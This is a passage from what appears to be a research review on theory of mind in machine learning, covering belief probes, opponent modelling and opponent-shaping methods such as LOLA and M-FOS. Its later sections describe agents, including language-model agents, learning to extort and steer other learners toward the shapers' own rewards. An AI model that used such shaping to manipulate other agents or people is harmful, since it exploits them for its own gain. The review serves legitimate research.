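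*From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) applied a similar method to models that take images as well as text, editing the attention heads that responded most to the difference between true and false beliefs.

### A network with separate channels

A researcher can also build a network with a part set aside for beliefs. Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* for an observer that watches simulated pedestrians and predicts where they are going.

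The simulated town has 24 places of six kinds, such as places to eat and places to study, with four of each. Every pedestrian has fixed preferences and a list of the places it believes are open. All 24 are open, so any belief that a place is closed is false. The pedestrian chooses a kind of activity, picks a place for it from those it believes are open, and takes a nearly shortest route there.

The observer estimates the pedestrian's desires from ten of its past walks. To estimate its beliefs, it compares these with five recent walks. If a pedestrian usually eats at one café but hasn't been there lately, it may think the café has closed. The observer then predicts the destination:

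destination = *F*(π̂, *b̂*, *z*)

Here *π̂* is the estimated preference for each of the 24 places, *b̂* is the estimated probability that the pedestrian believes each place is open, and *z* summarises the current walk so far. *F*, which Doering and colleagues call the goal head, receives nothing else about the pedestrian's past. *F* uses the belief estimate to make its prediction, whereas ToMnet's belief read-out did not affect its predictions of actions. A researcher can change *b̂* directly and run *F* again.

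Halfway through a walk, the observer's first choice of destination was right 36.3 per cent of the time, compared with 31.5 per cent for a comparison network. The comparison network had trained on the same labels for desires and beliefs, but its goal head took the raw summaries of past walks as input instead of the two channels. In another set of training runs, the comparison network was right 25.3 per cent of the time and the observer 19.6 per cent. Doering and colleagues therefore present the separate channels as a way to make the network editable, and don't claim that they always improve its predictions.

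The observer was not very good at working out beliefs. It got 76.1 per cent of the entries in pedestrians' belief lists right, but only about 13.5 per cent of the entries were "closed", so calling every place open would have scored about 86 per cent. A better measure is the F1 score for closed places, which combines the share of them that the observer finds with the share of its "closed" answers that are correct. The observer's F1 score was 0.39 on the test walks, compared with about 0.24 for calling every place closed.

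Doering and colleagues attribute the low score largely to the shortage of closed places, because the score rose to 0.52 when they added pedestrians who believed up to 12 places were closed. But false beliefs were then so common that calling every place closed would have scored about 0.46, so the observer's lead over that trivial answer shrank.

### Changing desires and changing beliefs

Interventions on desires worked well. When Doering and colleagues replaced a pedestrian's estimated preferences with those typical of another activity, the observer gave places for that activity a higher probability. Halfway through the walk, the intervention raised the combined probability of those places by about 15 percentage points on average, or by 34 points when the researchers wrote the new preferences by hand.

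For beliefs, the researchers marked the pedestrian's actual destination as closed and the other three places of the same kind as open, but only when the destination was one of the pedestrian's three favourites. Pedestrians in the simulator never go to a place they believe is closed, so a goal head that had learned this rule would have cut the destination's probability to almost nothing. Instead, the probability fell by 1.5 percentage points for familiar pedestrians and 2.4 points for new ones. The other three places together gained only about 0.6 points, because some of the lost probability went to places of other kinds.

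After the researchers accounted for repeated walks by the same individuals, the fall was of borderline significance for familiar pedestrians (p = 0.052) but still clear for new ones (p = 0.0006). In a wider test that was not restricted to favourite places, marking the destination as closed slightly raised its probability when false beliefs were rare and lowered it by about one point when they were common.

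Doering and colleagues also checked whether the observer's new prediction matched where the simulator would send a pedestrian with the edited belief. It matched in 6 to 9 per cent of cases. The simulator chooses among the other three places of the same kind, so even picking one of those three at random would match about a third of the time.

The goal head may have learned to give the belief channel little weight because the estimates it received in training were so unreliable. It could also predict nearly as well without them, since an observer with no belief channel came within one percentage point of the full one. The belief channel is easy to read and has some effect on predictions, but this effect is much smaller than the effect of the belief itself on the pedestrians.

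The designers also chose the channel's name. They trained it on the simulator's record of what each pedestrian believed, which nobody has for real people. A pedestrian's beliefs stayed fixed throughout each walk, so the observer never had to infer how seeing or missing an event would change them. It could have learned to record which places a pedestrian had been avoiding lately, and nothing in the data distinguishes that from a belief that those places are closed. The observer also received no information about which places were really open, so it had no estimate of the true state to keep separate from the pedestrian's beliefs.

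Ehrlich and colleagues found that a network can develop separate representations without being designed to. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to predict the signals that two simple automata sent each other. Linear probes could read a separate estimate of each automaton's hidden state. Replacing one of these estimates moved the network's predictions about 98 per cent of the way to what the new estimate implied, although this worked less well for some other pairs of automata. However, these estimates are the network's own beliefs about the automata, and the automata had no false beliefs about a world that the network could see more fully.

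### Plans in reinforcement-learning agents

The closest work on agents trained by reward concerns the agents' own plans. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The agent's designers gave it neither a model of the game nor a planning procedure.

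Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to predict, for each square of the board, the direction in which the agent would next step onto it or push a box off it, if it ever did. Each probe used only the 32 activations for that square as input. These probes did far better than probes that used the board instead of the activations, and their combined predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

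The researchers then tested whether these routes guided the agent. They built levels with a short route and a long one, and added the probe's weights for a chosen answer to the activations for a square:

*g′* = *g* + *w*ₖ

To make the agent take the long route, the researchers added the probe's weights for "never" to the activations along the short route, and its weights for the correct direction to those at the start of the long route. With edits at the network's last layer, the agent solved the level by the long route in 98.8 per cent of cases when the edit concerned its own path and 80.6 per cent when it concerned a box's path. Edits of a similar size from untrained probes succeeded in 27.8 and 4.1 per cent of cases, respectively. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) also used probes to edit activations, and measured how often the agent's next action changed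 to match the edit.

Nobody appears to have published an equivalent test for false belief in reinforcement-learning agents. Sokoban has only one player, who can see the whole board, but the same method could work in Standoff. Suppose a rival sees the larger treat go into box 2 and the smaller into box 4, and the treats then trade places behind the wall. A player trained by reward should take the larger treat from box 4, because the rival will go to box 2. If probes found one representation of where the rival thinks the larger treat is and another of where it really is, the researcher could change each in turn:

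| Change to the player's activations | Where the rival should then go | What the player should do |
|---|---|---|
| None | Box 2 | Take box 4 |
| Rival's belief: larger treat in box 4 | Box 4 | Switch to box 2 |
| Rival's belief: larger treat in box 5 | Box 5 | Still take box 4 |
| Player's own belief: larger treat in box 5 | Box 2 | Switch to box 5 |
| Random change of the same size | Box 2 | Still take box 4 |

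The third row tests whether the two representations are separate. If the supposed representation of the rival's belief were part of the player's own view, the player would go to box 5 for the treat. An edit could also test for the intervening variable that Whiten proposed, since a single change to it should alter both which box the player chooses and whether it hurries.

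## Is modelling an opponent a form of theory of mind?

Opponent modelling means predicting another agent's policy, goals or beliefs in order to choose a better response. The "opponent" may also be a partner. Some agents have a component designed to represent the other player, unlike the Standoff players whose networks are probed for a rival's belief.

An agent does not always need such a model. He, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2016), in *Opponent Modeling in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an opponent whose policy never changes is just part of how the world behaves. If *o* is the opponent's action and π(*o* | *s*) its policy, then

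P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) = Σₒ π(*o* | *s*) × P(*s′* | *s*, *a*, *o*)

and ordinary reinforcement learning can handle the left-hand side without separating out the opponent. A separate model becomes useful when the agent meets opponents with different policies, or one that changes its policy.

### Counting moves

The simplest opponent model is a tally. In fictitious play, the agent assumes that its opponent picks each action with a fixed but unknown probability, and estimates that probability from past moves. After *n* moves, of which *n*ₐ were action *a*, the estimate is

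(*n*ₐ + α) / (*n* + *K*α)

where *K* is the number of possible actions and α sets how strongly the agent expects them to be equally common. ToMnet's simplest experiment used this formula with five actions and one observed move. In rock-paper-scissors with α = 1, an opponent that has played paper six times, rock three times and scissors once has an estimated probability of 0.54 of playing paper next. The best reply is scissors.

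A tally of this kind does not represent what the opponent wants, sees or knows. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011; first published in 2005) calls such models subintentional and distinguishes them from intentional models, which attribute beliefs, preferences and rational choice to the other agent.

### Learning a summary of the opponent's habits

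He and colleagues replaced the tally with a neural network. Their agent, DRON, has one network that processes the state of the game and another that turns a description of the opponent's past behaviour into a learned embedding. In one version, the embedding sets the weights *w*ᵢ for combining several "expert" estimates of an action's value:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*)

If one expert values a move at 0.5 and another at −0.5, and their weights are 0.8 and 0.2, the move is worth 0.3. The experts have no labels, but training on reward alone can lead them to specialise in different kinds of opponent.

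The researchers tested DRON on a small grid-based football game against a scripted opponent that either attacked or defended for the whole game. The description of the opponent included how often it had approached or avoided the agent and how often the agent had lost the ball to it. A win was worth 1 and a loss −1.

| Agent | Average reward against attackers | Average reward against defenders |
|---|---|---|
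| Trained only against attackers | 0.897 | 0.480 |
| Trained only against defenders | −0.272 | 0.504 |
| Trained against both, no opponent model | 0.811 | 0.498 |
| DRON, embedding added to the state | 0.875 | 0.493 |
| DRON, weighted experts | 0.870 | 0.486 |

DRON's whole advantage came from games against attackers. It did slightly worse than the agent without an opponent model against defenders.

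The other test was quiz bowl, in which players hear a question word by word and can interrupt to answer. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 5. DRON played against the recorded timing of human players and used each player's error rate, experience and average interruption time. The version with weighted experts averaged 1.29 points a question, compared with 0.95 for the agent without an opponent model. It had learned to wait longer against cautious players.

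These descriptions record a player's habits and don't change with the subject of the question. One of the questions was about ribosomes, and DRON couldn't anticipate that a biologist who usually waits might answer it early. *BRExIt* (2022) describes a successor, DPIQN, that merges DRON's two networks into one, but DPIQN also models the opponent's policy.

### Asking what one would want in the other's place

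Raileanu, Denton and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, built an agent that infers another player's goal by finding the goal that would have made the agent itself act the same way. The method is called Self Other-Modeling, or SOM. The agent's policy network takes as inputs the state, the agent's own goal and an estimate of the other player's goal. To form the estimate, the agent runs the same network from the other player's position, with the two goals swapped, and adjusts the unknown goal until the network gives a high probability to the move the other player just made. The network's weights stay fixed while it does this.

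In one game, two partners collect coins of three colours. Each partner has a goal colour that the other doesn't know, and both receive

(coins of one goal colour)² + (coins of the other goal colour)² − (coins of the third colour)²

There are four coins of each colour, so taking all eight useful coins earns 32 points and taking all twelve earns only 16. SOM agents learned to pick up more coins of their partner's colour than of the useless colour. Raileanu and colleagues also trained agents to predict the partner's next action, including an adaptation of DRON. These agents predicted about half of the actions correctly but did not work out which colour the partner was meant to collect, and they took as many useless coins as coins of the partner's colour.

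In a competitive game where two players needed some of the same scarce ingredients, SOM agents won about 75 to 80 per cent of games against agents without goal inference, which won 15 to 20 per cent. The SOM agents lost by a clear margin to an agent given its opponent's true goal. Across the three games in the paper, SOM agents settled on the right goal in roughly 60 to 80 per cent of episodes.

A goal is a mental state, so SOM attributes more to the other player than a tally does. But both players see the whole board, and the agent assumes that the other player sees what it sees. That assumption would mislead it about Sally. Suppose she leaves a marble in the basket and a ball in the box, and Anne swaps them while Sally is out. When Sally goes to the basket for her marble, an agent using SOM would infer from the true state that she wants the ball.

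*When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?* (Petran and Edelkamp, 2026) studies two players competing for food in a walled gridworld, where each sees only the area around itself. A transformer uses the learner's recent observations to produce a map of where the opponent is probably going. The policy network receives this map as an extra layer of the board.

The map made training more reliable. Without it, some training runs failed in three of the four settings that used the simplest learning rule, while no run with it failed. The map also helped against an unfamiliar opponent that collected food. Against one that chased the learner, the advantage disappeared in well-trained settings, because that opponent was heading for the learner itself. Petran and Edelkamp then blanked out the map after training. On the board with densely packed food, the advantage survived, so the map had helped there mainly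 by making the policy easier to learn. On the sparser board, the agents still relied on the map, and more so when they could see less.

An opponent in this game could be mistaken, for example by walking towards food that the learner has already eaten out of its sight. The training labels would not show the mistake, because each step is labelled with the location of the food the opponent reached next. Steps towards the missing food would be labelled with the location of whatever the opponent ate afterwards.

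### Beliefs about the world and about each other

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's interactive POMDP does represent such mistakes. In an ordinary POMDP, an agent's belief state covers only the states of the world, *S*. In the interactive version, agent *i* has a distribution over the state of the world together with a model of agent *j*:

*bᵢ* ∈ Δ(*S* × *Mⱼ*)

Δ means "the set of probability distributions over", and *Mⱼ* is the set of possible models of *j*. An intentional model contains *j*'s own belief, along with what *j* can do, what it can observe and what it wants. Since *j*'s belief may in turn cover models of *i*, the nesting could go on for ever, so the designer has to stop it at some level:

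level 0: *b*ᵢ,₀ ∈ Δ(*S*)

level 1: *b*ᵢ,₁ ∈ Δ(*S* × *M*ⱼ,₀)

level 2: *b*ᵢ,₂ ∈ Δ(*S* × *M*ⱼ,₁)

In one example game, a tiger is behind one of two doors and a prize is behind the other. An agent earns 10 points for opening the prize door and loses 100 for opening the tiger's. It can give up 1 point to listen for the tiger's growl, which it hears from the correct door 85 per cent of the time. With two agents, each has to consider the other, because the tiger moves to a random door whenever either of them opens one.

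At the start, neither agent knows where the tiger is, and *i* knows that *j* doesn't know. Both listen, and *i* hears a growl on the left. It can't hear what *j* heard, but it can work out the probability of each combination:

| Where the tiger is | *j* heard it on the left | *j* heard it on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.72 | 0.13 |
| Right | 0.02 | 0.13 |

In the top right and bottom left cells, *j* leans towards the wrong door. Agent *i* therefore assigns a probability of 0.15 to *j* being misled, and keeps this separate from its own probability of 0.85 that the tiger is on the left. If *i* had seen the tiger, the table would have only one row, but *j*'s belief would still have its own entries.

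Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compared this agent with one that treated *j* as noise and always expected it to listen with probability 0.8 and open each door with 0.1. In a three-step game where *i* began with no information about *j*'s belief, the agent with the nested belief changed its prediction after hearing one growl from the left and no door. It then expected *j* to listen with probability 0.966, open the right door with 0.025 and open the left with 0.009. This agent could expect more reward than the other in games of two or three steps. In the two-step game, the advantage came only from knowing how many steps *j* had left. Modelling *j*'s beliefs began to help at three steps.

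The cost rises steeply with each level. Take Sally's marble, which is in the basket or the box, and round every probability to the nearest tenth. Counting only beliefs of the level just below, and assuming the agents differ in nothing else, gives:

| Level | What the belief is about | Combinations it covers | Possible beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Where the marble is | 2 | 11 |
| 1 | Where it is, and Sally's level-0 belief | 22 | About 44 million |
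| 2 | Where it is, and a rival's level-1 belief | About 89 million | About 8 × 10⁷² |

In practice, an agent considers only a few models. With at most *M* models at each level, solving a problem at level *l* requires solving on the order of *M*ˡ ordinary POMDPs, or about 1,000 for ten models and three levels. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2014), in *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs*, reduce the computation by keeping a set of sampled beliefs at each level, but this does not reduce the number of plans the agent has to compare.

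### How much each further order helps

Adding levels of nesting to an opponent model may not help enough to justify the extra effort. De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2013) measured the benefit by having simulated agents play each other in four competitive games in *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?*

In rock-paper-scissors, a zero-order agent expects its opponent to repeat its usual moves, so if the opponent has mostly played paper, the agent plays scissors. A first-order agent looks at its own past moves. If it has mostly played paper, it reasons that the opponent will expect paper and play scissors, so it plays rock. A second-order agent assumes that the opponent is reasoning about it in this way. If the opponent has mostly played paper, the agent reasons that the opponent will expect scissors and play rock, so it plays paper.

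No agent knows its opponent's order of theory of mind in advance. For each order above zero, each agent keeps a confidence *c*, which it updates at a learning speed λ. When that order's prediction is wrong, *c* becomes (1 − λ)*c*. When the prediction is right and no lower order made the same one, *c* becomes (1 − λ)*c* + λ. With λ = 0.6, this raises a confidence of 0.9 to 0.96. The learning speed also sets how quickly the agent forgets old moves.

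In Limited Bidding, another of the games, each player has tokens worth 1 to 5, bids one in each round and can use each only once. These were the results when an agent met an opponent one order below it, with average scores running from −1 to 1:

| Orders | Rock-paper-scissors | Limited Bidding |
|---|---|---|
| First against zero | Wins on average if its λ is above 0.1 | Wins on average if its λ is above 0.08 |
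| Second against first | Wins by slightly less | Wins if its λ is above 0.12, with scores 0.13 lower on average |
| Third against second | Small advantage, sometimes loses | Scores above 0.1 only if the opponent never learns |
| Fourth against third | The faster learner wins | No advantage |

Rock-paper-scissors has only three moves, so higher-order agents soon run out of different predictions. De Weerd and colleagues therefore tried a version with five moves, where each move lost to exactly one other, but the third-order agent's advantage was still small. In a version where each move lost to two others, opponents were harder to predict and theory of mind generally helped less. In *Agent-based models for higher-order theory of mind* (2014), the same researchers also found diminishing returns above the second order among agents that traded with each other.

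These gains depend on a predictable opponent. In all four competitive games, a player that chooses at random can hold any opponent to an average of zero. The players have the same information about the game, so they can be wrong about each other's next move but not about where something is. A first-order agent that switches from paper to rock exploits such a mistake. Its record of what the opponent expects is just a tally of its own past moves, which it puts through its own decision rule. A small addition to a frequency model can therefore produce a simple form of belief attribution.

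### When the information changes but the habits do not

A model of an opponent's policy can predict well without being able to represent a false belief. For example, a rival might watch food being hidden in one of two boxes over a hundred episodes. The food sometimes moves to the other box, always in the rival's view, and the rival always goes to the food, which ends up on the left 60 times. In the next episode, the food goes into the left box and then moves to the right. The rival should go right if it sees the move and left if a wall hides the move.

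| What the model represents | Prediction if the rival saw the move | Prediction if it missed the move |
|---|---|---|
| Frequencies of past choices | Left, about 60% | Left, about 60% |
| A policy of going to the food | Right | Right |
| A goal, combined with the true state | Right | Right |
| A goal and a belief | Right | Left |

The tally favours the right answer when the rival doesn't see the move, but only by luck, because it makes the same prediction when the rival does see it. The test is whether the prediction changes when only the rival's information changes.

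A learned policy model could pass if its training included blocked views, because it could learn that the wall matters, though perhaps only as a rule about behaviour. The tally and SOM have a more basic limitation, because neither has an input for what the other agent has missed.

One can reply that the purpose of theory of mind is to predict behaviour, so a model that predicts well enough to win serves that purpose. Premack and Woodruff called it a theory partly because it can be used to make predictions. De Weerd et al. also apply the term broadly. They count the program that won a rock-paper-scissors contest in 2000 as using theory of mind because it attributed to its opponent an intention to win. The program looked for patterns in its opponent's moves and allowed for the opponent doing the same. He et al. wanted the best reward rather than an accurate simulation of the opponent. When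 all players can see everything, a separate record of the opponent's beliefs about the board would add nothing.

This is a good reason not to build belief models where they aren't needed, but it doesn't make every predictor a theory of mind. De Weerd and colleagues themselves define theory of mind as predicting others by explicitly attributing mental content to them. By that definition, the interactive POMDP counts as theory of mind but fictitious play doesn't. SOM attributes goals but not beliefs, so it counts as a partial theory of mind.

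The interactive POMDP gets the last row of the table right because its designer specifies what the rival can observe. An agent that learns from experience has to learn this as well, and it was the part that generalised worst in Michelson and colleagues' modular Standoff system.

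## Is shaping how an opponent learns a form of theory of mind?

An opponent model helps an agent respond to another player. If that player is also learning, the agent can influence what it learns, because the agent's behaviour is part of that player's experience. Opponent shaping means choosing actions or parameter updates for their effect on how another agent learns. Some researchers have linked it to theory of mind, although its best-known experiments use games in which neither player can be wrong about the state of the world.

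### How LOLA shapes an opponent

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced the idea with a learning rule called LOLA. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the parameters of two agents' policies, and *V*₁ and *V*₂ the total reward each agent expects. An ordinary or "naive" learner treats the other's policy as fixed and changes its own parameters in the direction that raises its expected reward fastest:

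Δθ₁ = δ ∇₁*V*₁(θ₁, θ₂)

Here ∇₁ means the slope with respect to agent 1's parameters, and δ is the size of the step. A LOLA agent assumes that agent 2 is about to take a step of this kind, with size η:

Δθ₂ = η ∇₂*V*₂(θ₁, θ₂)

It then tries to maximise its own value after that step, *V*₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂). If the step is small, this is approximately

*V*₁(θ₁, θ₂) + (Δθ₂)ᵀ ∇₂*V*₁(θ₁, θ₂)

The second term is what agent 2's step is worth to agent 1. Agent 1 can influence it because θ₁ appears in the formula for Δθ₂. Differentiating with respect to θ₁, while treating ∇₂*V*₁ as fixed, gives the LOLA update:

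Δθ₁ = δ [∇₁*V*₁ + η (∇₂*V*₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂*V*₂]

The first term in the brackets is the ordinary gradient. In the second, ∇₁∇₂*V*₂ measures how a change in agent 1's parameters would alter agent 2's learning step, and ∇₂*V*₁ measures how much agent 1 gains when agent 2's parameters change.

Suppose each agent has only one parameter. Agent 1 sets *x*, agent 2 sets *y*, and their rewards are

*V*₁ = *y* − *x*²/2

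*V*₂ = *xy* − *y*²/2

Agent 1's reward rises with *y* and falls as it moves *x* away from zero. Agent 2's reward is highest when it sets *y* equal to *x*. If both are ordinary learners, agent 1 follows the slope −*x* and agent 2 follows the slope *x* − *y*, so they settle at *x* = 0 and *y* = 0, where both get zero reward. Agent 1 never raises *x* to increase *y*, because it treats *y* as fixed.

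If agent 1 is a shaper, it also counts the effect of *x* on agent 2's next step. Each unit of *y* is worth 1 to agent 1, and each unit of *x* adds 1 to agent 2's slope. If agent 1 assumes a step size of 0.5, its slope becomes −*x* + 0.5. It settles at *x* = 0.5, agent 2 follows to *y* = 0.5, and agent 1 earns 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.375. Agent 2 also benefits, earning 0.125. Agent 1 could briefly earn 0.5 by dropping *x* to zero, but agent 2 would then learn to lower *y*.

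The result depends on the step size the shaper assumes. If agent 2 always catches up, the best choice is *x* = 1, which gives agent 1 a payoff of 0.5. The shaper stops halfway because it accounts for only part of agent 2's eventual response. If it assumed a step size of 2, it would settle at *x* = 2 and get a payoff of 0.

### Results in the prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. They get −1 each if both cooperate and −2 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 0 and the other gets −3. Defecting always gives a player a higher score in a single round, but in the iterated version a player can respond to what the other did in earlier rounds. Foerster and colleagues gave each agent a policy of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous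 round.

Pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98 per round, close to the −2 that constant mutual defection earns. Pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 and mostly learned tit-for-tat. This strategy gives a learning opponent a reason to cooperate, because always defecting against it earns 0 in the first round and −2 in every later one, while always cooperating earns −1 in every round.

When a LOLA agent played a naive learner, it averaged −1.28 and the learner −1.54, so both did better than two naive learners playing each other. A second-order agent, which anticipated its opponent's LOLA update, averaged −1.17 against a LOLA agent. This was slightly worse than the −1.04 that two LOLA agents averaged against each other in the same experiment.

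These LOLA agents knew their opponents' parameters and could calculate both players' expected rewards exactly. The researchers also tested neural-network policies in the Coin Game, a gridworld where taking a coin of the other player's colour costs that player two points. LOLA agents that knew each other's parameters took coins of their own colour about 80 per cent of the time. Those that had to estimate the parameters from behaviour did so about 60 per cent of the time.

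LOLA assumes that the opponent is a naive learner, which is false when two LOLA agents meet. *COLA* (2022) describes the resulting behaviour as "arrogant", because each agent expects to shape the other without adapting in return. This can lead to heavy losses in the game of Chicken, where two players drive towards each other and each loses 100 if neither swerves. LOLA agents tended to go straight, which taught most other learners to swerve. But two LOLA agents playing each other averaged −85.96 in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022).

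### Shaping without the opponent's gradients

Lu and colleagues designed M-FOS to shape an opponent by looking more than a few learning steps ahead, without differentiating through the opponent's learning rule. M-FOS treats the whole learning process as a "meta-game". Each move is to choose the policy for the next episode, and the reward is what that policy earns. After each episode, the opponent updates its policy as usual. M-FOS plays through many such updates and learns by trial and error which sequence of policies earns the most in total.

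In the prisoner's dilemma, M-FOS exploited naive learners far more than LOLA did:

| Agent | Its average reward | Naive learner's average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | −1.98 | −1.98 |
| LOLA | −1.30 | −1.52 |
| M-FOS | −0.51 | −2.14 |

M-FOS first played tit-for-tat until the learner was cooperating, then alternated between defecting and a policy close to extortion. An extortionate policy rewards the opponent just enough to keep cooperation its best response, while the extortioner keeps most of the gain. The learner kept adjusting to a policy that was about to change, and scored less than the −2 it could have guaranteed by always defecting.

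Lu and colleagues also report that M-FOS exploited LOLA, scoring −0.73 to LOLA's −2.09. But they trained M-FOS with two optimisation methods and reported the better result for each opponent. With the other method, M-FOS scored −1.03 and LOLA −1.02, so M-FOS did not exploit LOLA. When M-FOS agents trained together, they learned something close to tit-for-tat and averaged −1.01. This training began with naive opponents and gradually replaced them with other M-FOS agents.

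M-FOS still needed a lot of information in these small games, because it took both players' current policies as input. In the Coin Game, it received only information about how earlier episodes had gone. Shaper, the method in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023), simplifies M-FOS by using a single network with memory both to play the game and to shape the opponent.

Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, corrected a problem with how such methods assign credit. A learner usually plays a batch of games in parallel before each update, so one action by the shaper slightly changes the opponent's behaviour in every later game. Suppose there are 100 parallel games, and defecting once earns the shaper 1 extra point in one of them but costs it 0.05 points in each of the 100 games that follow the update.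 The average effect per game is

1/100 − 0.05 = −0.04

so the shaper should cooperate. A method that follows only the one game and its continuation would calculate 1 − 0.05 = 0.95 and defect. The researchers' method counts the effects on the whole batch. It needs no access to the opponent's policy or learning rule, though the agent must remember many episodes to see how its opponent is changing. Agents trained this way learned to cooperate in standard social dilemmas, including one that required coordinating over many steps.

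### Advantage alignment

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, replaced LOLA's second derivatives with a simpler calculation. An action's advantage is how much better it is than the agent's average action in the same situation. An ordinary learner makes actions with a positive advantage more likely. An agent using advantage alignment instead uses

*A*\*₁(*t*) = *A*₁(*t*) + βγ [Σₖ γᵗ⁻ᵏ *A*₁(*k*)] *A*₂(*t*)

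where the sum runs over earlier steps *k*, γ discounts those that happened longer ago, and β sets the strength of the shaping. *A*₁ and *A*₂ measure how good agent 1's and agent 2's actions have been for each of them. Suppose an action costs agent 1 something (*A*₁ = −0.5) but helps agent 2 (*A*₂ = 1), and βγ = 0.4. If the game has been going well for agent 1, with a bracketed sum of 2, the modified advantage is −0.5 + 0.8 = 0.3, so the agent becomes more likely to help. If the sum is −2, the modified advantage is −1.3 and the agent becomes less likely to help. The resulting policy in the prisoner's dilemma closely resembles tit-for-tat.

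The derivation assumes that the opponent prefers actions with higher expected value. Agent 1 must estimate how good each outcome is for the opponent, but it doesn't need the opponent's parameters. A LessWrong essay, *Opponent shaping as a model for manipulation and cooperation*, points out that this estimate requires seeing the opponent's rewards. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives a version of the formula for more than two agents.

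Researchers have also applied shaping to language models. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) uses advantage alignment to train models to cooperate without being easy to exploit. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) introduces ShapeLLM, a model-free method in which one language-model agent influences another's learning only by playing against it. In competitive games and the prisoner's dilemma, the shapers steered their opponents towards outcomes that maximised the shapers' own rewards. In a modified prisoner's dilemma and in the stag hunt, where both players gain by coordinating, they led their opponents to cooperate. These results show that one language model can shape another's learning, but they don't show that the shaper represents what its opponent believes.

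### Inferring the other player within a game

An agent can also adapt without changing its parameters, which researchers call in-context learning. A recurrent network or transformer can use the history of the game to infer how its opponent plays and adjust its own play. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) used in-context learning to produce shaping without a mechanism designed for it.

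The agents played 100-round prisoner's dilemmas. Half of their opponents were other learning agents and half followed randomly chosen fixed strategies, and the agents weren't told which kind they faced. Two training methods, one of them a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, led to cooperation. When the researchers told the agents who their opponents were, the agents learned to defect. They also learned to defect when they trained only against other learning agents, although this comparison also removed the pretraining that one of the methods normally used.

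To explain the cooperation, Weis and colleagues trained agents in stages. They first trained an agent against fixed strategies, and it learned to identify its opponent's strategy and respond well within a single game. They then froze its parameters and trained a second agent against it. The second agent learned to extort the first by exploiting how it adapted. When two extortionate agents trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation. An agent that already knows its opponent's strategy doesn't have to adapt during the game, which may be why identifying the opponents removed the cooperation.

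Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, trained a network called DUOS to update an agent's policy after each match. When in use, DUOS has no access to the opponent's parameters, policy or rewards. Its information about the opponent comes from the match, mainly as a tally of how often the opponent chose each action in each situation. DUOS had the highest average score in a tournament against other shaping methods, and the highest score when playing itself. However, in self-play training, the researchers gave both copies credit for their average reward. That directly encourages cooperation, so the self-play result doesn't show that two self-interested shapers would learn to cooperate.

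### What the shaper needs to represent

OpenAI's post announcing LOLA, *Learning to model other minds* (2017), called it "a small step towards agents that model other minds". OpenAI observed that an ordinary deep reinforcement-learning agent does not distinguish another learner from, say, a tree. The LessWrong essay says that shapers use a "theory of mind" model, "or at least" a theory of how others learn. By contrast, *A Survey and Critique of Multiagent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) discusses LOLA separately from theory-of-mind methods, in which agents have explicit beliefs about the mental states of others.

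LOLA represents how an opponent's policy will change, because its update includes the opponent's learning step. In the example, agent 1 uses the fact that raising *x* makes agent 2 raise *y*, but it doesn't use anything agent 2 believes. Agent 2 has no belief about *x* that could be mistaken, and its learning depends on the actual value of *x*. The iterated prisoner's dilemma can't produce a false belief about the state of the world either, since both players see the outcome of every round.

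A naive learner assumes that its opponent's policy will stay the same, and M-FOS exploits this by changing its policy just as the learner has adapted to the old one. One could object that the learner therefore has a false belief, but the assumption is built into its learning rule and doesn't change with what it observes. Sally's belief about the marble does depend on what she has seen, so she wouldn't go to the basket if she had watched Anne empty it.

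Other shapers may not represent the opponent's learning. M-FOS learns by trial and error which policies earn high reward over many episodes, and it could exploit patterns in how the opponent changes without representing why it changes. Steering how something develops isn't enough for theory of mind, since a gardener who ties a young tree to a stake influences how it grows without attributing a mind to it.

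The best argument for a broader notion is that LOLA uses the other agent's goal to predict how that agent will learn. If agent 2's reward were −*xy* − *y*²/2 instead, agent 2 would raise *y* when *x* fell. The shaper would then settle at *x* = −0.5 and again earn 0.375. It acts differently because agent 2's goal is different, whereas a gardener with a stake doesn't have to consider a goal. Like the agent that inferred its partner's favourite coin colour, LOLA therefore has part of a theory of mind, although its designers supply the opponent's reward function.

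People also understand each other as learners. A teacher chooses an exercise for what a pupil will learn from it, and someone who knows Sally well may expect her to start checking the box after she has found the basket empty several times. An observer that knows only her current belief and desire would not predict this change. Such predictions can reasonably count as theory of mind if they depend on the other's goals or experience. Even so, a model of how an agent learns is not a model of what it believes, so success at shaping can't substitute for a false-belief test.

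### Shaping beliefs directly

Sane, Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping*, developed a shaper that does refer to belief. Their method, D-BOS, is for games in which players have secret roles. The shaper estimates the probability *b*(*z*) that an observer gives to the shaper having role *z*. After the shaper takes action *a*, the estimate becomes

*b′*(*z*) ∝ π(*a* | *z*) × *b*(*z*)

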